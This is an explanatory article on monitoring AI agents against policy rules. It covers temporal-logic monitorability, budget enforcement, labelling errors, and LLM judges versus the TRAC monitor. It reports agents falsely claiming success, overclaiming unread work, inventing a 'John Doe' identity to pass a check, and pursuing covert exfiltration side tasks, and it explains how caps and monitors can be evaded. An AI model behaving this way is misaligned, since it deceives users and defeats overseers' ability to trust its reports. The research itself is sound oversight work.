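| Strongly monitorable | Settle every run | "The agent's first action is a greeting" |
| Safety | Detect every violation | R1 |
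| Guarantee | Detect every satisfaction | "The agent greets the customer at some point" |
| Monitorable after every beginning | Always still have a verdict within reach | R3 and "never reveal another customer's data", as one rule |
| Weakly monitorable | Reach a verdict on at least some runs | "A chat that opens with a booking request contains no cancellation; in one that opens with a complaint, R3 applies" |
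| Not monitorable | Never reach a verdict | R3 |

A rule is strongly monitorable exactly when it is both a safety property and a guarantee property. Every rule that is either a safety property or a guarantee property is monitorable after every beginning, and every rule monitorable after every beginning is weakly monitorable. The converses of these last two implications are false.

In the weakly monitorable example, the monitor can never reach a verdict if the chat opens with a complaint, but it keeps running and looks no different from a monitor that still might. Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, suggest using such monitors anyway, but having them explicitly stop when they enter a state from which no verdict is reachable. Software can find these states by examining the monitor's state machine. The paper applies this to a rover that inspects a nuclear facility,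 where computing power is scarce. An airline would benefit more from knowing that the chat is no longer being checked than from saving computing power.

A policy usually contains many rules, so it matters whether rules that are monitorable separately remain monitorable when combined. Amjad and colleagues proved that they do for any finite number of rules that are monitorable after every beginning. But joining just two weakly monitorable rules with "and" can produce a rule that is not weakly monitorable.

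A rule can be monitorable under the usual definition even if no monitor can ever report a violation of it. An example, adapted from a construction of Amjad and colleagues, is the rule "every complaint eventually gets an answer, or the airline at some point shuts the service down". The rule is monitorable after every beginning because a shutdown would satisfy it, but no monitor can report a violation because a shutdown might still come. Anyone who wants a monitor to catch violations should therefore ask whether the rule is a safety property, or at least what its safety part is, and not just whether it is monitorable.

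### Runs that end

No chat is infinite, and once one is over, every complaint in it has either been answered or not, so R3 is either true or false. Alpern and Schneider treat a finished run as infinite by repeating its final state forever, so a chat that ends with an open complaint violates R3. Aceto and colleagues point out that every rule is monitorable if every run is finite and the monitor can observe the end.

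But the observer often cannot tell whether a run has ended. A customer who has stopped typing may have left, or may be on a plane and write again after landing. The complaint may also continue by email. If the airline declares a chat closed after 48 hours of silence, it has in effect added a deadline, with the same consequences for what the rule means.

A monitor's task is harder when it cannot observe that a run has ended. Suppose a run may stop at any moment, even before the first event, without any signal. A monitor that settled every run would have to settle the empty run, before anything had happened. Since verdicts are final, the same verdict would then apply to every possible run. Aceto and colleagues conclude that under these conditions a monitor can completely settle only rules that all runs keep or all runs break. It cannot completely settle even "the agent's first action is a greeting",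 because an agent that crashes before its first action produces no event to judge.

Another proposal is for the monitor to give provisional verdicts on whether the run would satisfy the rule if it stopped now. R3 is then provisionally violated while a complaint is open and provisionally satisfied otherwise. Amjad and colleagues object that the verdict can depend on when observation happens to stop. In their example, a light flashes on and off forever, and the rule is that it must be on infinitely often. The provisional verdict changes with every flash, although the light satisfies the rule. Likewise, an airline that answers every complaint within minutes would appear to violate R3 in a 5 p.m. report if a customer had complained at 4:59. Provisional verdicts are therefore useful for tracking which complaints still need an answer, but they are poor evidence about the agent.

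### No violation so far

What an operator can conclude when a monitor reports no violation depends on the rule. If the rule is a safety property, a correct monitor reports every violation at some point in the run, so a run that has actually ended without a report complied with the rule. While the run continues, the next event could still break the rule, for example by being an unchecked cancellation.

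For other rules, even if the monitor never reaches a verdict, that may not show whether the run satisfies the rule. Bauer and colleagues give the example ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ □p, which is monitorable after every beginning. A run in which p alone holds at every step satisfies it, and a run in which q alone holds at every step breaks it, but the monitor outputs "not yet settled" forever on both. With R3, the monitor does this on every run. An agent that ignored every complaint for a year would produce the same verdicts as one that answered each within the hour.

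A clean record on R1 also proves little if the agent rarely had occasion to break the rule. Suppose the airline reports 10,000 chats without a violation, but customers asked to cancel in only 12 of them. The record then provides almost no evidence of what the agent does when someone wants to cancel.

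## Budgets and other resource limits

R2, "Refunds in one day total at most $1,000", depends on amounts as well as on the order of events, so its monitor has to add up the refunds. The same kind of rule can limit many other resources. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) limit tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), calls to outside services, web searches, computing time and dollars, and halt an agent when it exhausts any one of them. They cite a team whose two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, which cost $47,000. The team had set no limit and was not tracking the cost.

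### Four kinds of cap

| Cap on | Example | What the monitor stores | When a breach is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | "No refund above $300" | Nothing | At that refund |
| A running total | R2 | One number | When the total passes $1,000 |
| A sliding window | "Refunds in any 24 hours total at most $1,000" | Time and amount of each refund in the last 24 hours | When the total for the window passes $1,000 |
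| A long-run average | "Refunds average at most $100" | Sum and count | Never, while the run continues |

The difference between a daily total and a sliding window matters around midnight. An agent that refunds $1,000 at 11 p.m. and another $1,000 at 1 a.m. complies with R2 on both days but breaks the 24-hour rule.

A cap on an average, such as $100 per refund, is ambiguous. If it applies after every refund, a first refund of $101 breaks it. If it applies to the long run, no finite record can break it, because enough small refunds later could bring the average down. Fixing the number of refunds or the time period removes the ambiguity. For example, an average of at most $100 over the first 50 refunds is the same as a $5,000 cap on their total. For time periods, *Trace checking of Metric Temporal Logic with Aggregating Modalities using MapReduce* (2014) has an operator for the average number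 of events per hour over, say, the last ten hours. An average of three per hour still allows 30 events in a single hour, so the language has a separate operator for the hourly maximum.

The money and tokens an agent uses accumulate, but other quantities can rise and fall, such as memory in use, battery charge or the set of permissions an agent holds. For these, the monitor can compare the current value with the limit and ignore the history. The timing of the monitor's checks matters for a time limit, as it does for the deadline on complaints. Ye and Tan check the elapsed time before each action, so a call that hangs can run past the limit before the next check.

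### Checking after spending, or reserving before

The monitor for R2 needs only a counter:

```
at midnight:           spent = 0
after a refund of x:   spent = spent + x
                       if spent > 1000: report "violated"
```

Suppose the agent refunds $400, $350 and $300 on one day. The counter reads 400, 750 and 1,050, so the monitor reports a violation of the $1,000 limit at the third refund, after the customer has been paid. The overshoot can be as large as the last payment, so an agent that had already refunded $999 could still refund another $5,000. If the airline also caps each refund at $200 and stops the agent at the first report, the day's total cannot exceed $1,200.

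To keep the total within $1,000, the system has to set the money aside before it pays:

```
before a refund of at most m:   if spent + reserved + m > 1000: refuse
                                otherwise reserved = reserved + m
after the refund settles at x:  reserved = reserved - m
                                spent = spent + x
```

As long as no refund exceeds the amount reserved for it, spent plus reserved never passes $1,000. The system now refuses the third refund.

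The airline knows the size of a refund in advance. A language model's token use is harder to predict because it depends on how much the model writes. Ye and Tan point out that providers report total usage only after a call has ended, so a check between calls cannot stop a single call from exceeding the budget. In one of their trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the system halted it.

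*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) compared the two approaches on a task that makes an agent keep retrying, with a two-cent budget. Two systems checked the cost after each call, and three others limited only the number of steps or turns. All five overspent in 30 out of 30 runs. Khan's own program, which reserved the worst-case cost before each call, never overspent. Khan had turned off the model's random sampling, so the 30 runs are closer to one observation than to thirty, but the program also stayed within budget in a further 160 runs at four levels of randomness.

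Khan's default estimate reserved four to six times the actual cost, and money held in reserve cannot pay for other work. Counting the tokens precisely beforehand brings the reserve close to the actual cost but adds roughly one to two seconds per call. The guarantee fails if the provider bills for more output than the caller allowed. This happens with reasoning models, because providers charge for hidden reasoning tokens that the output limit may not cover.

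Agents can manage a budget poorly even when they are told how much money they have left. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, gave agents tools with prices and reported the cost after each call. Strong models still frequently overspent, largely through repeated retries. More advanced reasoning models kept to the budget better but were so cautious that they fell well short of what it allowed.

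### A limit on the average run

Planning theory often limits cost in a weaker sense. A *Markov decision process* consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward r(s, a). A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a cost c(s, a) and a limit d. A policy π selects an action in each state, possibly at random, and the task is to find the policy that

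maximises E[Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

where E is the mean over all the runs that π could produce. A limit on every run would instead require Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d with probability 1.

Suppose 95% of an agent's runs cost $70 and 5% cost $400. The mean is 0.95 × 70 + 0.05 × 400 = $86.50, so the agent meets an average limit of $100 even though one run in twenty costs four times that much. The average limit still gives some protection. Since costs cannot be negative, a mean of at most $100 implies that no more than a quarter of runs cost $400 or more.

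Real agents' resource use can be similarly lopsided. Ye and Tan had pairs of agents write and review code for 70 problems, with and without limits. Without limits, the pairs used an average of 34,606 tokens per problem, well below the 50,000-token cap set for the limited pairs. But the standard deviation was about 73,000, so some runs must have used far more than 50,000. The limited pairs, which also had fewer rounds of revision and regular budget updates, used 90% fewer tokens on average. Their success rate was also lower, at 52.9% compared with 60.0%, but with so few problems the difference could be due to chance.

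No single run can violate a limit on expected cost, so a monitor that watches one run cannot detect a violation. An auditor has to estimate the mean from many runs, which is difficult when the expensive ones are rare. In the $70-or-$400 example, a sample of 20 runs has a 36% chance of containing no $400 run, which gives a mean of $70. If the sample contains two, the mean is $103, and the agent appears to break a limit that it actually keeps. An average limit may suit an airline that pays thousands of small bills from one account, but it is a poor fit for a customer whose assistant is spending the customer's own money.

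To stay within a limit on every run, a planner has to take into account what it has already used. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) therefore includes the remaining tool calls and tokens in the state. Liu and colleagues give zero reward to any run that goes over budget. This alone does not stop an agent from overspending, because a run that fails within budget also gets zero reward, so an agent with no chance of success loses nothing by continuing to spend. A separate check keeps their agents within budget by blocking any call that the remaining money cannot cover. Another check estimates the cost of the rest of the plan. It divides the price of each call by its chance of success to allow for retries, so a $2 call that works half the time counts as $4.

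### Measuring the distance from a violation

The verdict "violated" is the same for a day with $1,001 in refunds and a day with $9,000. *Signal temporal logic*, which engineers use for quantities that vary over time, such as a robot's speed, also gives each run a number called its robustness value, ρ:

- For x ≤ c at one moment, ρ is c − x.
- For "not φ", ρ is the negative of the value for φ.
- For "φ and ψ", ρ is the smaller of the two values, and for "φ or ψ" the larger.
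- For "always φ" over a period, ρ is the smallest value of φ in that period, and for "eventually φ" the largest.

A run satisfies the rule if ρ is positive and violates it if ρ is negative, and the size of ρ is the margin. On the day with running totals of $400, $750 and $1,050, the margins for R2 are 600, 250 and −50, so ρ = −50. If the last refund had been $230, ρ would have been 20.

Sakano, An and colleagues (2025), in *ROVER*, summarise the values from many runs by their sum, the worst value and the mean of the negative values. For 20 runs from the earlier example, 19 costing $70 and one costing $400, with a limit of $100 on each, the sum is 19 × 30 − 300 = 270, while the worst value and the mean of the negative values are both −300. The sum is positive whenever the mean cost is below $100, so it hides the expensive run just as a limit on the average cost does. Sakano and colleagues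 used these measures to guide how they retrained a racing-game driver and a mobile robot. The sum improved for all six rules, but the worst value improved for only three.

Values for different rules are not comparable. The airline could turn −50 into −5,000 by counting in cents. Sakano and colleagues warn about this but still combine several rules into one weighted safety score, so their weights must both reflect each rule's importance and convert between units. A rule like R1, whose labels are either true or false, has no natural margin.

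### When arithmetic makes monitoring unsolvable

The counter for R2 is a few lines long, but arithmetic makes monitoring much harder in general. Felli, Montali and colleagues studied rules that combine temporal operators with sums and comparisons, and that can relate a variable's current value to its next one, in *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (2022). They proved that no general method can always tell whether some continuation of a trace would still satisfy such a rule.

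The proof expresses a computer program as a rule. A program can carry out any computation using only two whole-number counters that it can increase, decrease and test for zero. The rule can require the counters to change at each step as the program specifies, and require the program to reach a certain line eventually. To give the right verdict at the start, the monitor would have to determine whether the program ever reaches that line, which no algorithm can do for every program.

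The difficulty is in detecting that a rule can no longer be satisfied. For example, a rule might require that x never decrease and that it equal 2 at some point. After the values 0, 1 and 3, x has not decreased, but it would have to decrease to reach 2, so no continuation can satisfy the rule. The monitor has to reason about numbers to detect this.

R2 avoids the problem if the airline does the addition outside the rule and records the running total with each event. The rule then only compares one number with 1,000. But the monitor can no longer use the fact that the total cannot go down during the day. Suppose another rule requires the agent to pay a $300 refund today, and the total is already $800. The agent can no longer comply with both rules, but the monitor will not report this until the agent pays or the day ends.

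Felli and colleagues found several classes of rules for which monitoring is solvable:

- **No comparison between steps:** for example, a cap on a recorded total.
- **Comparison without addition:** for example, "each offer is higher than the last".
- **Remainders of whole numbers:** for example, rules about days of the week, with some restrictions on other comparisons.
- **Bounded dependence on the past:** each value may depend on only a fixed number of earlier steps. A running total computed inside the rule does not qualify, because it depends on every earlier payment.

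A rule can fall outside these classes after a small change, such as requiring a minimum difference ("each offer beats the last by at least $10"). If such rules are allowed, the general problem is again unsolvable.

*Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)* (Gianola, Montali and Winkler, 2026) extends the comparison-only class to rules that look up values in a database, provided the references in the database do not form a loop. In the paper's example, an agent must keep the cheapest available concert ticket bookmarked. Once it has bookmarked one for less than €100, the monitor can rule out the agent ever settling on a particular €100 ticket.

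### Split, shared, late and idle spending

**Split payments** get around a cap on single actions. If refunds above $200 need a manager's approval, an agent can pay $600 without approval as four refunds of $150. An example rule in *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (2017) has the same weakness. After a transaction of 2,000 or more, it bars the customer from further transactions for three days, so someone who moves 1,999 at a time never triggers it.

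The remedy is to add up payments per customer over a time window. *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing* (2017) describes a monitoring tool, MonPoly, that can compute such sums and averages. The choice of rule still matters. One example limits the number of withdrawals that are at least twice the user's average over the last 31 days, so it would never count equal instalments. An agent could also spread payments over several accounts or space them further apart than the window. Someone has to decide which payments belong together, and a broad definition will also flag four honest claims from a family of four.

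**Shared budgets** can be overspent even when the cap applies to the total, because several agents can check the total before any of their spending is recorded. If two chats both read the day's total as $0 and each refunds $600, the airline pays $1,200, and a monitor that checks only one chat finds no violation. Khan reproduced this error with three agents that shared a budget of 60 units. Each agent estimated that its call would use 31 units, found the budget unused and made the call. The calls used 23 units each, or 69 in total, and the agents overspent in all 30 runs.

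When Khan made the check and the reservation a single indivisible step, only one agent could proceed, because two reservations would have needed 62 units. Dividing the budget in advance gave each agent 20 units, too little for any of them. Both methods kept to the limit but wasted capacity, since two calls would have cost only 46 units. *Agent libOS* (2026) also distinguishes a check, which sets no money aside, from a reservation, which does. It charges each cost to the process that incurs it and every process above it, so an agent cannot escape its own limit by delegating work.

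**Late costs** can break a budget even when every allocation adds up. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example with a grant of two payments:

1. A coordinator allocates one payment each to workers A and B, and B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost.
3. After a timeout, the coordinator assumes that A has failed and takes back A's allocation.
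4. B spends that allocation too.
5. A's original payment goes through, which makes three.

At the timeout, a slow payment looks exactly like a failed one, so no choice of waiting time solves the problem. Zhu and Wang's system keeps the amount charged until the payment service confirms that the payment went through, or proves that it did not and never will. Its ledger must always satisfy this equation:

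available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

"Quarantined" covers payments whose outcome is unknown, and "forfeited" covers amounts that the system has permanently written off because it could not establish the outcome. Spending stayed within the budget in tests with simulated crashes, lost replies and repeated messages. The guarantee requires every payment to go through the system's gateway, which an agent with its own bank password could bypass.

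The problem is simpler for a monitor that only reads records. If the refunds recorded so far exceed $1,000, R2 is violated regardless of what arrives later, because a missing refund can only increase the total. If they total $900, the monitor cannot confirm that the agent complied until the day's records are known to be complete.

A spending limit does not cover **idle resources**, which an agent holds but does not use. An agent that reserves the day's entire $1,000 refund budget and pays out nothing has spent $0, but no other agent can make a refund that day. A monitor therefore has to count what agents hold as well as what they spend. This includes permissions, although using a permission does not use it up. As Zhu and Wang observe, two workers can hold copies of the same permission without either exceeding its authority, whereas only one of them can spend the last dollar. An agent might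 collect access to payroll and customer records without opening either, and a monitor would detect this only by comparing the permissions the agent holds with those its task needs. Experiments on planners are needed to establish whether agents tend to do this.

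## What the monitor sees, and how its readings go wrong

The formula for R1 combines the labels *check* and *cancel*, but a separate component works out from the messages and tool calls which labels are true. If that component gets a label wrong, even a monitor without bugs can return the wrong verdict.

### From events to labels

Alamdari and colleagues call this component a *labelling function*. If P is the set of labels that the rules use, I the set of possible inputs to the agent and O the set of possible outputs, then the labelling function is

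L : (I × O)⁺ → 2ᴾ

It takes the history so far, a non-empty sequence of input–output pairs, and returns the set of labels that are true now. For *cancel*, the latest pair is enough, because it contains the call to the cancellation tool with B's number. Other labels depend on earlier steps. When the customer writes "yes, go ahead", the label "customer confirmed the cancellation of B" is true only if the agent had just asked about B.

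The definition allows any method, including a few lines of code, a trained classifier, a human reviewer or a language model. Code that matches a tool's name and a reservation number will almost never be wrong. A label such as "the agent greeted the customer warmly" takes judgement, so the airline would probably use a language model for it. Labelling is harder still for robots, because their inputs are camera images and other sensor readings. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the learned modules that turn such readings into labels as expensive, brittle and often out of line with what the labels are supposed to mean. The paper's own logic uses no labels and works directly on the numerical representations that a neural network computes from the readings, so the verdict depends on the quality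 of that network.

### Four places to read

A monitor for R1 could read the agent's own report, its tool calls, the results of those calls, or the airline's database. The table shows the verdict a monitor would reach from each source for three runs that end with the agent cancelling B.

| Before the agent cancels B | Agent's report | Tool calls only | Calls and results | Database when the agent cancels |
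|---|---|---|---|---|
| It makes no check but says it did; no flight flown | Pass | Violation | Violation | Pass |
| A check shows one flight flown; the agent says B is unused | Pass | Pass | Violation | Violation |
| A check shows no flight flown; the customer then flies | Pass | Pass | Pass | Violation |

The first two runs break R1 as written, while the third follows its wording but defeats its purpose. A monitor that sees both calls and results can correctly determine whether a run breaks the written rule. To catch the third run, the airline also needs the database.

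The agent's report is the least reliable of the four. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs by eight model families on τ²-bench. In 45% of the failed airline runs, the agent's last message claimed success. In one, the agent told a customer that it had updated the reservation and refunded $686, but the database had no record of either. Across all failed runs, the share in which the agent falsely claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

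These figures may include some truthful reports. Advani counted a failed run as a false success if the last message contained a phrase like "has been cancelled" and no admission of failure. An agent that cancelled a reservation against the policy and then truthfully reported the cancellation would be counted. However, human reviewers agreed with 92 of the 100 false successes they checked.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar problem in tasks that required agents to read a set of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file completely unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended with a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. An agent can produce such a report without intending to deceive. A monitor only needs to establish the failure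 as *MCAIR* (2026) defines it, which is a final report that claims completion when the trace does not support it.

A monitor that reads an agent's tool calls can see what the agent did, regardless of what it said. For example, Anthropic's classifier for approving its coding agent's actions reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the tools' results. Anthropic excluded the agent's messages because they could persuade the classifier to approve a bad action, and the results because they could contain an attacker's instructions. When the developers included both, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions.

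With this design, if the agent deletes "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the number or made it up. If it were monitoring R1, it could not determine whether a check had shown no flights flown or three. Some actions also never reach the classifier, including file reads, text searches and edits inside the project folder.

Anthropic later added information to the classifier's input. When the agent is about to upload code, the input now includes whether the destination is public, and when the agent is about to run a command that could discard unsaved work, it includes whether any such work exists. After changes of this kind, the share of synthetic attacks that the classifier missed in tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%.

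A monitor must read the results of calls as well as the calls themselves, because a call can fail. For example, a shop's policy requires the agent to identify a customer before opening an order. A monitor that reads only calls would accept a lookup that returned "user not found". Kamath and colleagues' formula for this policy therefore requires that the lookup succeeded, that the order exists, and that the shop's database lists the customer found by the lookup as the order's owner.

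The database shows what is true but not how the agent decided to act. τ²-bench grades runs by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one, so an agent that skips a check and happens to be right gets full marks. Advani cites a study by Cao, Driouich and Thomas that found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that the older τ-bench had graded as successes.

### Damage between the agent and the monitor

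Noise can also corrupt events on their way to the monitor. In *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) model four kinds of damage: an event can disappear, swap places with a neighbour, turn into another event, or arrive twice. They mention that messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order. They provide a logic for stating precisely which rules are immune to which kinds of damage.

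The airline's rules differ in this respect. Repeated records don't affect R1, because a second copy of a check or a cancellation does not change what the formula requires. But if the record of a check is lost, the monitor reports a violation that never happened, and if the record of a cancellation is lost, it misses a real one. Swapping a check with the cancellation that follows it also produces a false alarm. For R2, the order of refunds within a day makes no difference, but a $600 refund recorded twice counts as $1,200, which is over the $1,000 limit. The airline can prevent this by giving each refund a unique number and ignoring duplicates.

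### A proof that assumes perfect labels

TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), the monitor developed by Alamdari and colleagues, labels each step and then updates the formula by progression. They prove that TRAC is sound: for any formula in linear temporal logic and any finite history, a verdict of "violated" or "satisfied" holds for every possible continuation. The theorem assumes a perfect labelling function, which never assigns a wrong label and never leaves out a relevant one. Suppose instead that the labeller makes an error at 1% of steps, independently of one another. The chance of at least one wrong label in a run of 50 steps is then

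1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395

or about 40%. To bring it below 1%, the labeller would have to make no more than about one error in 5,000 steps.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that mislabels a certain phrase will probably mislabel it every time, so some runs will contain many errors and others none. Once the agent has really checked B, the copy of R1 for B is satisfied, and later labelling errors don't affect it. But if the labeller wrongly reports a check on B at any step before the cancellation, the monitor marks that copy as satisfied and will never report the violation. With an independent 1% chance of this error at each step, a cancellation without a check at step 50 has about a 40% chance of going unreported.

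Because one wrong label can permanently decide the verdict on a rule, Alamdari and colleagues also built a version of TRAC that restarts with the original formula after each final verdict. This version can count repeated violations and keep monitoring after a false one. But the reset can itself cause false violations, depending on what a label means. Suppose *check* is true only at the step where the agent makes the check. The check satisfies R1, the monitor resets, and a legitimate cancellation at the next step looks like a cancellation without a check. If the label instead means "the agent has already checked B" and stays true, the reset doesn't cause this error.

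### Logic against language-model judges

Many developers skip the formula and ask a language model to find violations in the log. Alamdari and colleagues compared these language-model judges with TRAC in three simulated environments. In the first, agents planned how a truck with four loading areas would deliver 20 packages, under 27 rules such as "package 2 before package 1". In the second, a text game, they prepared a meal under four rules, including one to examine each item right after taking it. In the third, they carried out a science task with a thermometer under five rules. The agents were several language models that knew the rules but sometimes broke them.

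The auditors then had to find every violation in the resulting logs. There were four methods:

- A judge got the log and the rules in English.
- A judge also got one to three examples of compliance or violation for each rule.
- A judge got the examples and, at every step, the true labels.
- A language model supplied the labels, and the resetting version of TRAC did the rest.

Six models took turns as judge and labeller, from the small Qwen 2.5 7B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of reported findings that are right) with recall (the share of true findings that the auditor reports):

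F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An auditor that finds eight of ten violations and also reports eight false ones has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of about 0.62. The researchers counted correct findings of both satisfaction and violation, and averaged over 40 runs.

TRAC with a language model as labeller had the highest F1 in all three environments, and even with small labellers it beat the largest models working as judges. In the third method, judges that received the true labels did not reliably improve, so their main difficulty was apparently working out what a sequence of facts implied for a rule.

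The labellers' accuracy varied more by environment than by model. Qwen 2.5 7B was right 77% of the time in the delivery task, 87% in the kitchen and 98% in the science task. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78%, 99% and 99%. All six models scored between 77% and 79% in the delivery task, which suggests a common cause. The models were prompted to judge whether an action satisfied a statement, and perhaps some statements, such as whether a loading area was free, could not be judged from the action alone. TRAC had no guarantee of soundness in the delivery task because more than a fifth of its labels were wrong, but it still beat the judges, so many of the errors evidently did not affect a verdict.

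The experiment is partly circular, because the researchers obtained the correct answers by running the same version of TRAC with perfect labels. This is reasonable for rules with an exact meaning. Whether package 2 arrived before package 1 is a matter of fact, and the logic computes it correctly. The method also does not favour TRAC's labellers, since a wrong label counts against them.

TRAC could not lose points for a bad formula, because the answer key used the same formula. The judges worked from the English rules, so where the English and the formula called for different verdicts, a judge who followed the English was marked wrong. This risk is smaller for many of the delivery rules, because software generated both versions from a common source, but people translated the rules for the other two environments by hand. The resets are a second possible source of bias. Suppose a rule says that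 a package should be loaded at most once, and its label is true only at the moment of loading. The monitor reports a violation at the second loading and then restarts, so it treats a third loading as the first. A judge who reports the third loading as another violation, as the English suggests, would lose a point. The results therefore show that TRAC applies a given formula better than the judges apply the corresponding sentence, but not that the formula expresses what the rule's author wanted.

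### Distance, rules and facts

To find out what makes the judging hard, Alamdari and colleagues generated random logs in which each step mentions an animal, a shape, a colour and a number. These are trivial to label, and earlier steps don't help predict later ones. The judge only had to say whether the complete log satisfied a rule, which it did half the time. The simple rule was "A happens, and later B happens", or ◇(A ∧ ○◇B). The complex rule was a tree with 16 sequences of events, any of which satisfied it. Each setting had 40 samples for each of ten random seeds.

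| What varied | Range | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between relevant events | 1 to 1,000 steps | Small models got worse from about 10 steps and fell to near chance; the strongest stayed accurate | The strongest models got worse too; small ones fell to chance |
| Number of rules at once | 1 to 20 | Accuracy fell, notably for small models | The strongest models got worse too |
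| Number of facts per step | One or more entities, each with four attributes | Small models got worse; the strongest stayed accurate | The strongest models got worse too |

Rewriting the rule more precisely, or adding its formula, did not reliably help.

These tests did not include TRAC, which makes no mistakes when the labels are right. They also gave the judges no tools. A current model with a programming environment could write a short script to check the order of events, and that script would in effect be a monitor. The models in the main comparison date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Still, a program that records whether an event has happened works as well after a thousand steps as after ten, and uses far less compute per step.

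Judges are also poor at telling whether an agent has really completed its task. Advani tested five models on this using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing yields 0.5, and no judge exceeded 0.65 under any prompt. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.576 with the full conversation and 0.640 without the agent's closing message. Four of the five judges improved when they could not read that message, which fits Anthropic's experience with its own classifier. Giving Sonnet the full task specification raised its score only to 0.632.

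A simple statistical classifier trained on the words in the conversations scored 0.83 on tasks it had not encountered. But it had learned the typical vocabulary of false success rather than how to verify anything. It scored only about 0.67 when trained on airline conversations and tested on shop conversations, or the reverse. In a preliminary test, rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed its classification in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases.

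### Invented identities

A label can be wrong even when every reading is accurate. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer in the shop domain of τ-bench who wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to share identifying information. The agent, running on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, called the tool that looks up customers by name and postcode, and entered "John Doe" and "12345". The tool accepted these details, the agent got access to the account and completed the task, and the benchmark graded the run as a success.

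A monitor for "identify the customer before changing an order" would read the right tool call, a result without an error, and then the change. It would mark "identity confirmed" as true, although the agent had confirmed nothing about the person in the chat. The final state of the database was also correct. Only comparing the tool call with the customer's messages would show that the customer never gave that name. The ownership condition in Kamath and colleagues' formula would help in many such cases, because an invented customer is unlikely to own the order.

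Sah and colleagues call these cases integrity leaks. They count an integrity violation when an agent makes up a parameter or uses an identifier that does not come from data it has retrieved. They found these in 93.7% of the shop runs with GPT-OSS-20B and 45.9% of those with the smaller GLM-4-9B. The first figure seems too high to consist only of cases like John Doe. Read literally, the definition also covers an order number that the customer typed into the chat. A script classified the runs, and the researchers cross-checked it with GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two models under study.

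They propose "strict grounding gates", which would reject any identifier that did not appear in an earlier tool result. Ordinary software can check this by searching the log, whereas language models that read only the text struggle to tell where a value came from. The customer has to supply the name and postcode for the first lookup, so for that call the gate would have to search the customer's messages instead. It would then stop "John Doe", but not someone who types in another person's details. Confirming that the person is the customer takes evidence from outside the log, such as a code sent to the customer's phone.

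### Rules too loose for a formula

Some rules can be broken in ways that nobody can list in advance. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, built monitors for one such rule, which forbids an agent to pursue a harmful goal of its own while deceiving people about what it is doing. Each monitor is a prompted language model that reads the user's messages, the tool calls and the tool results of a completed run, but not the agent's private reasoning, and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10. This scale worked much better than a yes-or-no answer when false alarms had to be rare.

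The researchers selected prompts using 2,000 synthetic runs written by language models, then tested them on 7,500 runs in which agents worked with real software in closed environments. In half the test runs, the agent had a secret second task, such as sending a confidential file to an outsider, and a program confirmed that the agent had succeeded.

Storf and colleagues measured the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates between 0% and 20%. Guessing would score 0.1 and a perfect monitor would score 1. The best monitors from a simple search over 15 prompts and three models scored 0.853 and 0.866, depending on which set of synthetic runs the search used. Refining the prompts further, by hand or automatically, usually didn't improve the scores and sometimes lowered them, because the prompts overfit the synthetic runs.

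These high scores suggest that a monitor can detect serious sabotage without a formal rule or access to the agent's reasoning. But Storf and colleagues chose flagrant side tasks and excluded runs in which the agent attempted one and failed, so the test probably contained fewer borderline cases than real use would. Half of the test runs were violations, whereas the researchers expect scheming to be rare.

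### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one action in 10,000 is a violation, and a monitor detects 95% of violations but also raises an alarm on 1% of permitted actions. In a million actions:

| | Violations | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alarms | 95 | 9,999 |

Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 are correct, or about 0.9%. In general, if b is the share of actions that are violations, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of correct alarms is

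d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would increase this share only from 0.94% to 0.99%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to one in 10,000 would increase it to about 49%. This is why Storf and colleagues ignored false-alarm rates above 20%, although even that cut-off is generous. At a 20% false-alarm rate, only one in 2,000 alarms in this example would be correct, even if the monitor caught every violation.

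The same arithmetic affects comparisons between monitors. Advani reports that the word-based classifier found 72% of false successes when it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, while the best judge found only 13%. But the published precision figures imply that about 7% of runs in the classifier's test were false successes, compared with nearly half in the judge's test. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs in that test could have found only about a fifth of the false successes. AUROC is a fairer comparison because it does not depend on how common false successes are. The classifier also scores higher on AUROC, but by a smaller margin.

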